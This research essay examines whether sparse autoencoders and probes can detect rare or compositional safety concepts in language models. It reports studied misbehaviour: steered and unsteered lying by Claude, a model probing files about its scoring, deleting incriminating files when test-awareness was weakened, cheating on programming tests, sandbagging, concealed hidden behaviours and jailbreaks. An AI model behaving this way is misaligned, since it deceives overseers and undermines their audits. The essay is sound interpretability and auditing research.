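Later training methods have greatly reduced the number of dead latents. In 2025, Anthropic described initializing a dictionary so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation at first. Its researchers think this is important for keeping latents alive. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), fewer than 0.025% of latents had not fired during the preceding ten million tokens, compared with 65% in the largest dictionary of 2024.

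This doesn't mean that newer dictionaries reach rarer concepts. A latent that fires on average once in a hundred million tokens would be silent in about 90% of ten-million-token samples. If only 0.025% of latents are silent in such a sample, at most about 3 in 10,000 can be that rare. A dictionary with many latents for very rare concepts would do badly on this test because many of them would be silent.

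Two later public collections cover more layers and models than Templeton and colleagues did, but with smaller dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million latents each. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Qwen3 chat models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. If the rule for Claude applied to these models, a concept would need to occur about once in a million tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent in the largest Gemma dictionaries, and about once in 65,000 tokens in the larger Qwen3 dictionaries.

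Additional latents may also represent common concepts instead of rare ones. He and colleagues compared SAEs for attention-layer outputs and found that, with the same number of active latents, larger SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently than smaller ones. They suspect the larger SAEs had split stable features into less consistent pieces.

Michaud and colleagues calculated how much this could matter for features that form curves or surfaces, which an SAE can keep dividing into smaller tiles. Suppose that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that a dictionary of $N$ latents finds grows only as

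$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature could absorb latents in this way, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. Their strongest evidence against it comes from SAEs trained on artificial features that varied in strength as well as position, as real features seem to. Adding latents stopped helping these SAEs after about two per dimension of the feature.

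### The arithmetic of pairs

Take "inspiring architecture", Wattenberg and Viégas's example of a pair that may be too rare for a dictionary to find. Suppose that each part occurs once in 10,000 tokens, independently of the other. The pair then has a frequency of

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

Eight billion tokens, slightly less than He and colleagues' training set, would contain about 800,000 instances of each part but only 80 of the pair. He and colleagues trained on batches of 20,480 tokens, so each part would appear about twice per batch and the pair about once in 4,900 batches. By the rule for Claude, a dictionary would need 10,000 live latents to have an even chance of including one for a given part, and 100 million to have the same chance for the pair. A combination of three such parts would occur once in a trillion tokens, or about once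 in 125 training sets of this size.

Real concepts are seldom independent. We can write

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = c\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

where $c$ is 1 for independent parts, larger for parts that tend to occur together, and smaller for parts that avoid each other. For the same two parts in eight billion tokens:

| $c$ | Expected instances of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 80,000 |
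| 10,000 (always together) | 800,000 |

If $c$ is 0.01, there is about a 45% chance that the training text contains no example. Words on the same topic tend to cluster, so many pairs are much more common than independence predicts. Stories about treacherous machines probably make AI and deception appear together more often in this way.

At the other extreme, the pair is common but its parts are hard to tell apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, learning to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. An auditor might then label a merged latent with only one of the two concepts.

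The rarity of a pair matters only if the network represents the pair with its own direction. If the network simply adds the direction for *inspiring* to the direction for *architecture*, the two latents fully describe the activation, so the dictionary doesn't need a latent for the pair.

When the network binds fillers to roles, the number of examples of each pair depends heavily on how specific the roles are. Suppose *model* occurs once in 10,000 tokens and is the agent in a tenth of those cases. Eight billion tokens then contain 80,000 examples of *model as agent*. With roles this broad, "the model deceives the user" could activate three common latents even if the sentence never occurred in the training text. But if the network uses a narrow role such as *agent of deceiving*, *model* can fill that role no more often than models and deception occur in the same sentence. If the two occur independently,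 that again means at most 80 examples.

The roles that fitted GPT-OSS best are in between, since they aren't specific to deception but a single task can have thousands of them.

### Using the common parts

An SAE has to learn a latent for a pair mainly from examples of that pair. A method that used an estimate of the network's rule for binding fillers to roles could also learn from every other sentence that contains one of the parts. If each example gives a noisy measurement of a vector, averaging $n$ of them reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 9 for 80 examples and about 900 for 800,000. Errors in the estimated binding rule would also affect the calculated vector for the pair, so the advantage would be smaller than these figures suggest.

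Composition can therefore make a rare concept easier to find. The direction for "the model as deceiver" can be calculated from common parts if the network's code is systematic and the filler vector for "the model" lies in the span of the fillers seen in the deceiver role. The name of an obscure toxin may have no common parts to use in such a calculation.

Wattenberg and Viégas make a related point about the narrow latents in existing dictionaries, such as the one for prepositions in scientific text. If these latents could be factored into their parts automatically, this would help identify the basic features and organize the catalogue. The narrow latents that waste capacity in an ordinary SAE would then also be evidence about the binding rule.

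### Choosing the training text

Researchers can train a dictionary on text where the concepts they want are more common, instead of enlarging it. Anthropic tried this in 2024, after finding few latents specific to biological weapons in its dictionary of 34 million. The closest ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things more generally, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data, the latent most important for predicting harmful prompts fired on discussions of modifying pathogens. Their informal note doesn't report how many such latents appeared or whether the dictionary covered other topics less well.

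Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a more systematic method, which they call a specialized SAE:

1. Collect a small amount of text on a topic. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens.
2. Search a large general collection for similar text. The physics search returned 13.9 million tokens.
3. Continue training a general SAE on the retrieved text.

Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when the SAE was tested on a different style of physics text. Judging by the words each latent made more likely, the specialized SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE that received further training on general text.

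Retrieval makes a pair more frequent but doesn't create more examples of it. If a search gathered all 80 examples of the earlier pair into 13.9 million tokens, the pair's frequency would rise from once in 100 million tokens to about once in 174,000. By the rule for Claude, a much smaller dictionary would be enough. But the SAE would still have only 80 different examples to learn from. Synthetic text can supply more, though the model may represent synthetic examples differently from real ones.

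Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the training loss. An ordinary SAE minimizes its average loss, so it can neglect a few bad cases. They replaced the average with a *tilted* loss,

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,t L_j}\right)$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on example $j$ and $n$ is the number of examples. When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is close to the worst single loss. Suppose that 99 activations have a loss of 1 and a rare one has a loss of 3. The average is 1.02. With $t = 5$, the tilted loss is about 2.08, and the rare activation gets more than 99% of the weight in the next training step.

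On physics text, tilting shifted the latents' coverage further towards rare words. It also tended to produce broader latents, which Muhamed and colleagues regard as trading some precise control for detecting more. However, the tilted loss gives extra weight to whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, which could include garbled text. It gives no extra weight to a dangerous pair of concepts that other latents reconstruct without error.

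Their main case study used short biographies. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed latents that carried information about gender and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Before the removal, its accuracy on the group it handled worst was 24.4%. Afterwards, the worst-group accuracy was:

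| | General SAE | Specialized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents removed | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Latents removed, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Smaller dictionary, latents removed | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Smaller dictionary, latents removed, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier almost eliminated the specialized SAE's advantage of 12.5 percentage points. The advantage remained large when the dictionary was cut to an eighth of its size, which suggests that specialized training helps most when the original dictionary lacks the relevant latents.

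The case study is weak evidence about rare dangers. Gender is a common concept in general text, and the specialized SAE was trained with the ordinary loss, not the tilted one. The researchers also chose which latents to remove by using labelled examples that exposed the bias. An auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have those labels.

Continued training may also fail to find new concepts. In 2024, researchers compared three ways to adapt SAEs to school and college textbooks. Continued training hardly changed the general SAE's latents, which mostly fired on the same texts as before. A small SAE trained only to reconstruct the general SAE's errors found rarer latents that were less similar to the existing ones. Two raters who didn't know where the latents came from also judged these latents more specific to the subject than those from a small SAE trained directly on the textbooks.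 But the SAE trained on errors was slightly worse at preserving the language model's predictions.

These results seem to conflict with those of Muhamed and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. A latent could fire on the same texts as before while making different words more likely. The comparison of textbooks also covered only one language model.

### Dangers missing from the data

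All of these methods require the auditor to know which topic to look for. An auditor can collect text about biological weapons or lying, but not about a danger that nobody has thought of. Even for a known danger, searching by topic doesn't distinguish who did what to whom. Text about users deceiving models resembles text about models deceiving users, so a search for one would also return the other.

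The training text may also omit the situations in which a model behaves badly. Templeton et al. used no text in the chat format Claude sees when it talks to users. He et al. trained on educational web pages, although the Qwen3 models they studied are chat models. McDougall et al. came closer to real use by continuing to train their SAEs on Gemma models' responses to prompts from public chat datasets.

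Rare behaviour can be missing from chat data too. If a model deceives its user in one conversation in a million, a random sample of a million conversations has about a 37% chance of containing no example. If it does so only during long tasks with access to real computer systems, ordinary chats may never contain an example. When the training data contains no examples, the frequency $p_i$ is zero, and a separate latent for the behaviour would not reduce the loss, however large the dictionary is.

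A behaviour can be absent from the training text and still use features that are common there. He and colleagues found latents that made Qwen3 models refuse requests, although the training text was educational web pages, which probably contain few chatbot refusals. They identified these latents by giving a model a harmful request with a refusal and checking which latents fired on the refusal. An auditor has no such example for a behaviour that nobody has observed or thought to write down.

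## Whether dangerous concepts are compositions

A dictionary can easily miss a rare combination of concepts, but that is a safety problem only if some dangerous concepts are combinations. The argument's third premise is that some are. To test this premise, we need to define a dangerous concept. We call a concept *safety-relevant* if learning that it was active inside a model would give the people in charge of the model a reason to step in or look more closely. This loose definition covers two quite different kinds of concept.

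### Reading about a lie and telling one

A model that summarizes a spy novel has to represent deception, and a model that deceives its user probably does too. Deception is a *topic* the model recognizes in the first case and a *state* of the model in the second. Templeton and colleagues made this distinction when they reported latents for deception, warning that a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying.

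Several of their more alarming latents look like topics. The latent labelled "treacherous turns" responds strongly to passages about a company that introduces adverts once it dominates the market, and about a prosecutor who can break a promise once someone has confessed. The passages for "biding time" include an army too weak to fight yet and someone waiting for revenge. None of the passages they print for these two latents involves an AI. In terms of fillers and roles, the latents pick out an act without specifying what fills the agent role.

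The context in which a deception latent fires sometimes indicates who is being deceptive. A latent that fires while a model writes its own answer is more worrying than one that fires on a document the user pasted in. But this is a rough guide, since the answer might be a short story about a con man or a warning about a fraudulent email.

A model can also be in a dangerous state without representing that state. For instance, it could favour some job applicants over others even though nothing in its activations represents favouritism. No dictionary would then find favouritism, whether or not the concept is compositional.

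### Five cases

Safety researchers look for concepts that need very different amounts of structure:

| Concept | Structure that would do | When it needs more |
|---|---|---|
| The model is refusing | Single direction | To tell apart its reasons for refusing |
| The text concerns weapons | Single direction for each topic | To tell attack from defence (filler-role pair) |
| The model is deceiving the user | Filler-role pairs | To identify the false belief (nested structure) |
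| The present situation is a test | Single direction | To represent someone else's belief about a test (nested structure) |
| The model does X only if Y | Relation across tokens, for the condition Y | To find the rule itself, which no activation has to contain |

Refusal is the simplest case. It always consists of the model refusing the current request, so there are no roles to mix up.

For weapons, detecting the topic is often enough, because a company may want to review every conversation about making pathogens more dangerous. But the topic doesn't reveal what the user wants. The passages that most strongly activate Templeton and colleagues' latent for developing biological weapons read more like security briefings than recipes. Distinguishing a pathogen someone wants to strengthen from one someone wants to defeat requires a filler-role pair. Dangerous knowledge that the model isn't using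 is stored in its weights and may leave no trace in its activations.

Deception requires more structure, because to deceive someone is, roughly, to try to make them believe something one takes to be false. An alarm could work with only *model as deceiver* and *user as deceived*. An auditor who also wants to know what the lie is about needs that structure to include the content of the belief, such as "the files are safe".

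A model can believe that it is in a test without a nested representation. It only has to represent the present situation as a test and act accordingly, without also representing itself as having a belief. Nesting becomes necessary when the belief is someone else's, as in "the user thinks that this is a test".

The last case is hard for SAEs for a different reason. Suppose a model praises any work by employees of a certain company. When someone else asks for feedback, the model's representations of the company and of the inclination to praise may both be inactive. When an employee asks, one latent might represent the employer and another the inclination to praise, but the rule connecting them is in how later layers compute the second from the first. An SAE describes activations on one input at a time, so finding the rule requires comparing inputs or tracing the computation between layers.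 The condition may also depend on a relation across tokens, since the user could have mentioned the employer a thousand words earlier.

### Where a single direction works

The best evidence for simple safety concepts comes from refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers computed a difference between two average activations,

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

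where the averages are over harmful and harmless instructions. They then removed this direction from the model's activations at every layer and token:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. After the removal, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests.

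*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) complicates this picture. It reports cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to requests that were harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 increased refusals in almost the same way, including refusals of harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals sounded.

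Removing a direction was more selective. Without the direction for harmful requests, the model still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues also examined SAE latents just before the model's answer. They found that many kinds of refusal share a core set of latents, and that other latents are specific to particular topics and styles.

Refusal takes more directions than researchers first thought, but an SAE can learn them, and apparently does, so none of this makes refusal compositional in the sense that matters here. *Minionese* (2026) also recounts that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for the harmfulness of a request, at the instruction itself, and another for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. A model that has fallen for a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safety training) may therefore still represent the request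 as harmful while it complies. An auditor would want to know when that happens. This combination is easy to detect because the two directions can be read separately and neither involves a role that something else could fill.

Steering experiments by Templeton and colleagues also support the view that dangerous concepts are simple directions, though less strongly. The researchers set individual latents in Claude 3 Sonnet to several times their highest natural values. At five times the maximum, a latent for secrecy made Claude plan in its private notes to lie to the user, and one for insecure code made it write code with a classic memory bug. Directions that respond to a topic can evidently also produce the matching behavior. But such high values don't occur naturally, so the experiments don't show whether the same latents are active when Claude lies without steering.

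In one case, Claude said something false without being steered. Asked to forget a word, it claimed that it had, though a model of this kind can't. Just before the answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Raising that latent to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. The latent helped to expose a falsehood, but someone searching the labels for "deception" would have missed it because its label doesn't mention deception.

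### Where the roles make the danger

Suppose a model working as an office assistant reads an email in which an employee plans to destroy evidence. Latents for concealment, files and deletion could all be active, just as they could if the model itself were planning to destroy the evidence, but only the model's own plan would be an AI safety incident.

Negation causes a similar problem because "I am dangerous" and "I am not dangerous" share most of their concepts. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself, the most active latents included some for destructive AI. They cautioned against reading malice into this, since Claude may use the concept of a harmful AI to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless.

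Topics and states do get mixed up in practice. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic described in April 2026 how it had used latents to screen transcripts from the model's training:

1. An automated process picked out latents for listed concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, by comparing contrasting pairs of examples. The researchers added other latents that they had noticed in individual transcripts.
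2. They flagged a transcript if a latent's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which the latent had fired for a dull reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction.
4. Staff read the most worrying of what remained.

In one surviving transcript, the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored, and a latent for strategic manipulation was active during the search.

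The third step uses the transcript to determine whose manipulation it is, which the latent alone doesn't show. This is decent evidence that useful latents can leave the agent unspecified. But the chosen latents may have been broad, and the same dictionary could contain narrower ones for the model's own manipulation, so this isn't evidence that SAEs lose bindings. The screen also worked despite the ambiguity, though it required extra reading. It would miss a danger only if the relevant latent stayed inactive, and it can't count those cases because it starts from active latents.

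The evidence on beliefs about tests points the other way. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments with invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. The researchers weakened directions associated with tests. Some were SAE latents, and others came from differences between paired statements, such as one in which the assistant is talking to a user and one in which it is undergoing a test. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when the researchers weakened the directions from paired statements.

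The effect varied a lot. Bad behaviour rose only from zero to a few percent on 50 tasks that tempted the model to sabotage research, and it stayed at zero on another set about financial crimes. In the invented scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often under even the most effective interventions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did with no intervention (about 11%).

Weakening one of the latents, labelled "fake or suspicious content", made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, for example by training on user data marked "do not use". The label sounds like a topic, but the latent may work as a belief that the present situation looks fake. A single direction may be enough for that belief, because the model is already judging the present situation and may not need an explicit link to it.

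Still, four such latents predicted the model's natural behaviour poorly. Anthropic measured them in an earlier version of the model, on 1,000 responses to 100 prompts. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the latents separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. This may have explanations that don't require binding. Anthropic suspects that both the model's awareness of tests and its tendencies to behave well or badly have many dimensions. Randomness could also matter, since a model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time.

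### Comparisons with linear probes

If SAEs captured the concepts that matter for safety, classifiers that use their latents should detect those concepts well. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful intent, where a user asks for help with something harmful. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different sources and included jailbreaks that were absent from training.

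A linear probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly on the new sources, scoring 0.999 where guessing would score 0.5. The best single latent couldn't fit the training prompts. About 20 latents together could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new sources.

Composition is a plausible cause here, because some of the prompts depended on it. The researchers had placed harmful requests inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. In the main test, the tasks were to repeat the request in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. These prompts contained all the dangerous words, but the user wasn't asking the model to carry out the request.

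The linear probe's success counts against this explanation. The probe uses only one direction, and its overall score is too high for it to have failed on many of the wrapped prompts. By that layer, the network seems to have computed what the user was asking for and represented it in a form that needs no unbinding. A relation between parts can become a single direction if the model uses the result. These SAEs did not learn a latent for that direction, although an SAE could have.

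Smith and colleagues found more ordinary problems. Their SAEs were first trained on general text, and further training on chat transcripts closed about half the gap. The SAEs also discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new sources than one trained on the originals, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. Possible causes they considered include missing latents, badly learned ones, and latents for accidental patterns in the data. They also questioned whether harmful intent is a simple function of a few basic concepts. That doubt is compatible with composition, but equally with harmful intent being a fuzzy category that depends on the values of whoever labels the examples.

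They guessed that several of these causes contributed, and their team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards. They also mention that Apollo Research, a safety organization, tried both methods on deceptive behaviour and found that linear probes did better.

The pattern holds outside safety too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They imagined a researcher who tries five standard methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With SAE probes added to the options, the researcher would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score went down slightly.

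They expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, so they tried training sets with as few as two examples, very unequal classes, or wrong labels. SAEs did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. Templeton and colleagues had earlier found latents easier to interpret and better for steering than directions computed from a handful of examples, but those tasks differ from classification. In one comparison, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use every token of a text instead of only the last. It fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could combine tokens too.

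Composition can't be the main reason for these losses, because many of the tasks only require detecting one simple property. In one case, the researchers found that the cause was instead that a latent for the phrase "living room" was too narrow. It scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when they translated the test texts into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. An auditor relying on this latent would miss mentions of living rooms in French text.

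More general failures of SAEs could also explain missed safety concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) reports that SAEs of different sizes tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. Engels suspects the cause is features that are active too often for a method that looks for sparse ones. A model's sense of its own role might be one such feature, since it could persist through a whole conversation, but this is a guess.

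### Audits of hidden behaviour

Audits are closer to the real problem than classification tests, where the researcher knows the concept in advance, because an auditor doesn't know what is wrong. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. They repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

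With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The paper also cites a 2025 audit in which three of four human teams detected a hidden objective.

Most of the 14 behaviours depend on a condition, usually just a topic. The nearest thing to a missed composition is Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The trigger is a particular filler, *Anthropic researcher*, in a particular role, *user*. The agent found this behaviour using a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. With that tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs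 on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Neither SAEs nor any other tool that reads activations helped the agent find the behaviour.

The SAE tool may have failed for reasons other than composition. It ran the model on 50 generic prompts and showed the agent the most active latents, leaving out tokens where those latents had no common theme. If none of the prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the condition was never met, and even a perfect list of pair latents would have shown nothing. Even if one prompt in a hundred did, a random set of 50 would contain none about 60% of the time. The tool also used an existing dictionary for the original Llama model, so it may have had no latent for anything the extra training added.

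The same tool succeeded once, with a model that was sceptical about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. On one version of this model, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Three other tools led to 14 or 15 successes. The SAE latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent a topic to ask about, and it discovered the scepticism that way. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests, and the SAE showed a latent for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent wasted this lead by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

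*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a smaller study, describes an audit of models that deliberately hid their abilities. The auditors hadn't used SAEs, so the researchers later tried them on two of the models, already knowing whether each was hiding its abilities. Some of the most active latents looked suspicious, but similar latents might have led an auditor to accuse an innocent model. The researchers remained largely divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

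None of the work reviewed here documents an SAE missing a dangerous concept because the concept was compositional. Every miss has a simpler candidate explanation: the prompts didn't trigger the behaviour, the dictionary was trained on the wrong data, its latents were too narrow, or the agent ignored a good clue. The studies don't rule out composition either, because they weren't designed to test for it. To show that composition caused a miss, researchers would need to swap the roles in a dangerous situation and show that a probe trained on labelled examples can distinguish the two versions but the latents can't. They would also need to show that the dictionary's training data contained enough examples of each version.

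### Known and unknown dangers

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many of the negative results come from tasks that don't suit SAEs. They distinguish acting on a known concept, such as deciding whether a text mentions dogs, from discovering an unknown one, such as what makes people click on a headline. For a known concept, researchers can label examples and train a probe. SAE latents start at a disadvantage there because the SAE loses information when it computes them from the activation. But a probe can't propose a concept that nobody has thought of. An SAE can help with discovery by supplying a long list of candidates to search.

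In one of their examples, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for *rabbit* and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggested that it had chosen its rhyme in advance. Further experiments confirmed this. Errors do less harm here than in an alarm that depends on the latent firing every time, because researchers can check a suggested concept by other means and then ignore the latent.

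Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might think the most important problems involve known concepts, or doubt that the distinction explains so much. Anthropic's screening of training transcripts fits their view poorly, since it began with a list of known concepts and still found useful episodes. However, Anthropic followed up each hit with other checks, which is how Peng and colleagues recommend using latents.

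Their distinction matters for hidden combinations because an unsuspected danger is an unknown concept. Nobody can train a probe for it, so the poor performance of SAEs compared with probes is largely irrelevant here. An SAE can also be useful without a latent for the whole combination. As with AI regulation, a latent for one part may be enough to lead a researcher to ask the right question.

The remaining risk is that a label describes a relation that the latent doesn't track. In the position paper, one latent from an SAE trained on US congressional speeches is labeled "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". Some of the passages that activate it fit the label, but one is the old saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, which isn't about Congress. The latent may well respond to inaction by anybody, with Congress included in the label because the inaction criticized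 in those speeches is usually its own. A latent for deception could get the label "the model deceives the user" in the same way, if the model was the deceiver in most of the passages used to name it.

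## Methods that could recover bound concepts

The argument's last premise is that other methods would not catch a rare and dangerous combination either. A linear probe can learn to detect who deceives whom, but only after someone has suspected the deception and collected examples of it. Several newer methods try to detect a combination without examples of it, by using what it shares with more common ones. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) found only a handful of recent interpretability studies that analyse this kind of multiplicative structure, and no earlier interpretability survey that covers them.

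### Probes built from fillers and roles

The tensor product probe that Lee and colleagues trained on OthelloGPT read the board as accurately as separate linear probes, using shared vectors for squares and contents. To adapt it to deception, an auditor would:

1. List the roles (deceiver and deceived) and the parties who might fill them.
2. Collect activations from texts for which the right answer is known.
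3. Fit the probe as before, with the roles in place of the squares and the parties in place of their contents.

The probe can then score *model as deceiver* even if that pair never occurs in the examples, provided that the examples include the model as the deceived and other parties as deceivers. But if the probe is trained to identify the deceiver and the answer is never the model, it learns to give the model a low score in that role. To prevent this, the auditor would also have to leave the pair out of the scoring during training. Othello has four missing pairs of this kind, because the centre squares are occupied from the start and never become empty. Those four squares are outliers in Lee and colleagues' plots.

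Roles can also have parts. A second version of the probe used separate vectors for rows, columns and contents, and was again almost perfectly accurate. A probe of the same form could build the narrow role *agent of deceiving* from *agent* and *deceiving*. Both probes are tiny (the second has 65,670 parameters), but OthelloGPT is also tiny, with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers.

DISCOVER works in the opposite direction, starting with fillers and roles and calculating the activation they should produce. McCoy and colleagues have used it on models with up to 27 billion parameters. An auditor would label the fillers and roles in ordinary texts, fit the formula, calculate the direction for the missing pair, and use Zhang and McCoy's recipe to turn it into a detector. The auditor can also use the fit to check the roles. If *deceiver* and *deceived* predict the activations no better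 than word positions do, the network may not encode the deception at that token, or the auditor may have chosen the wrong roles. Neither method can identify a role or filler that the auditor left out.

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, chose the code themselves and trained a network to translate into it. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 numbers, all 1 or −1, and bound concepts by elementwise multiplication ($\odot$). The analogy "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso" became

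$$y = \mathrm{sign}(\text{denmark}\odot\text{krone} + \text{mexico}\odot\text{peso})$$

They condensed a language model's last-token activations, from the middle layer to the final one, into a single vector. They then trained a three-layer network with 55 to 71 million parameters on about 396,000 analogies to predict $y$ from that vector. To query a prediction, they multiply it by the vector for *mexico* and find the closest concept vector, which should be *peso*.

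The researchers did this for six models with 355 million to 109 billion parameters. On analogies with new wording and no last word, the probe's best guess was the missing word in 83% of cases on average. It often found the answer when the model didn't give it. For Llama 4 Scout, the largest model, the right word was missing from the model's top five predictions in nearly half of cases, and the probe still extracted both words of the pair in 70% of those.

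This may overstate what was in the activations. The test reused word pairs from training, so the network could have learned to pair *Mexico* with *peso* and supplied *peso* when the activation contained only *Mexico*. Bronzini and colleagues checked that shuffled activations and unrelated concepts gave poor results, but neither check rules this out. A better check would withhold some pairs from training. On analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe found no concepts about 90% of the time in the two models the team examined.

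The code would also have to change to represent deception. Elementwise multiplication is commutative, so $\text{model}\odot\text{user}$ is the same whoever deceives whom. Introducing role vectors would fix this by making the target $\text{model}\odot\text{agent} + \text{user}\odot\text{patient}$, but someone would have to label the roles in the training texts. The probe could then detect unexpected combinations of listed concepts, but not concepts missing from the list.

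### Reading out whole statements

When a model binds tokens with matching tags, a probe has to compare two tokens. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool that does this and reports the result as statements, such as "Alice lives in Laos". Their texts described two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The tool has three steps:

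1. For each of these four categories, a simple probe checks every token and reports a value, such as *Laos*, or nothing. The vector for *Laos* is the average activation for that country minus the average for all countries.
2. A matrix $H$ measures how well the tags of two tokens match. For activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$, the score is roughly $Z_s^{\top} H Z_t$.
3. The tool attaches each country, occupation and food to the name with the best-matching tag.

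Finding $H$ is the difficult part. The researchers took a text such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru" and moved the tags to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then shifted Alice's activation by $x$ and that of Laos by $y$, and shifted Bob and Peru the opposite way. Let $F(x, y)$ be the average probability that the model gives the right country. It starts at 0.5 and rises only if $x$ and $y$ give Alice and Laos matching tags, so its second derivative reveals which directions match:

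$$H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

Estimating $H$ from labelled examples of bound tokens would capture only the tags in those examples. The derivative also covers directions that the model would treat as tags but that are not in the examples.

Feng and colleagues fitted the tool to Tulu-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model, using sentences from fixed templates. They tested it on short stories and their Spanish translations. Its statements overlapped with the correct ones nearly as much as the model's answers to direct questions did, with a score within 10% of the model's. Because the tool assembles statements from parts, it doesn't need a training example for every combination of person and country.

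Feng and colleagues also tested the tool in three situations where the model's answers didn't match the text: when the prompt contained instructions meant to mislead the model, when the model had a backdoor from training, and when it showed gender bias. They report that in all three, the tool's statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. For example, if a text says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, a biased model might swap their jobs in its answer while its activations still link Greg to nursing. A tool that reads what a model has understood when the model says something else would be useful to an auditor. But the facts in these tests were in the text, so the tool didn't have to read a plan that the model had formed itself.

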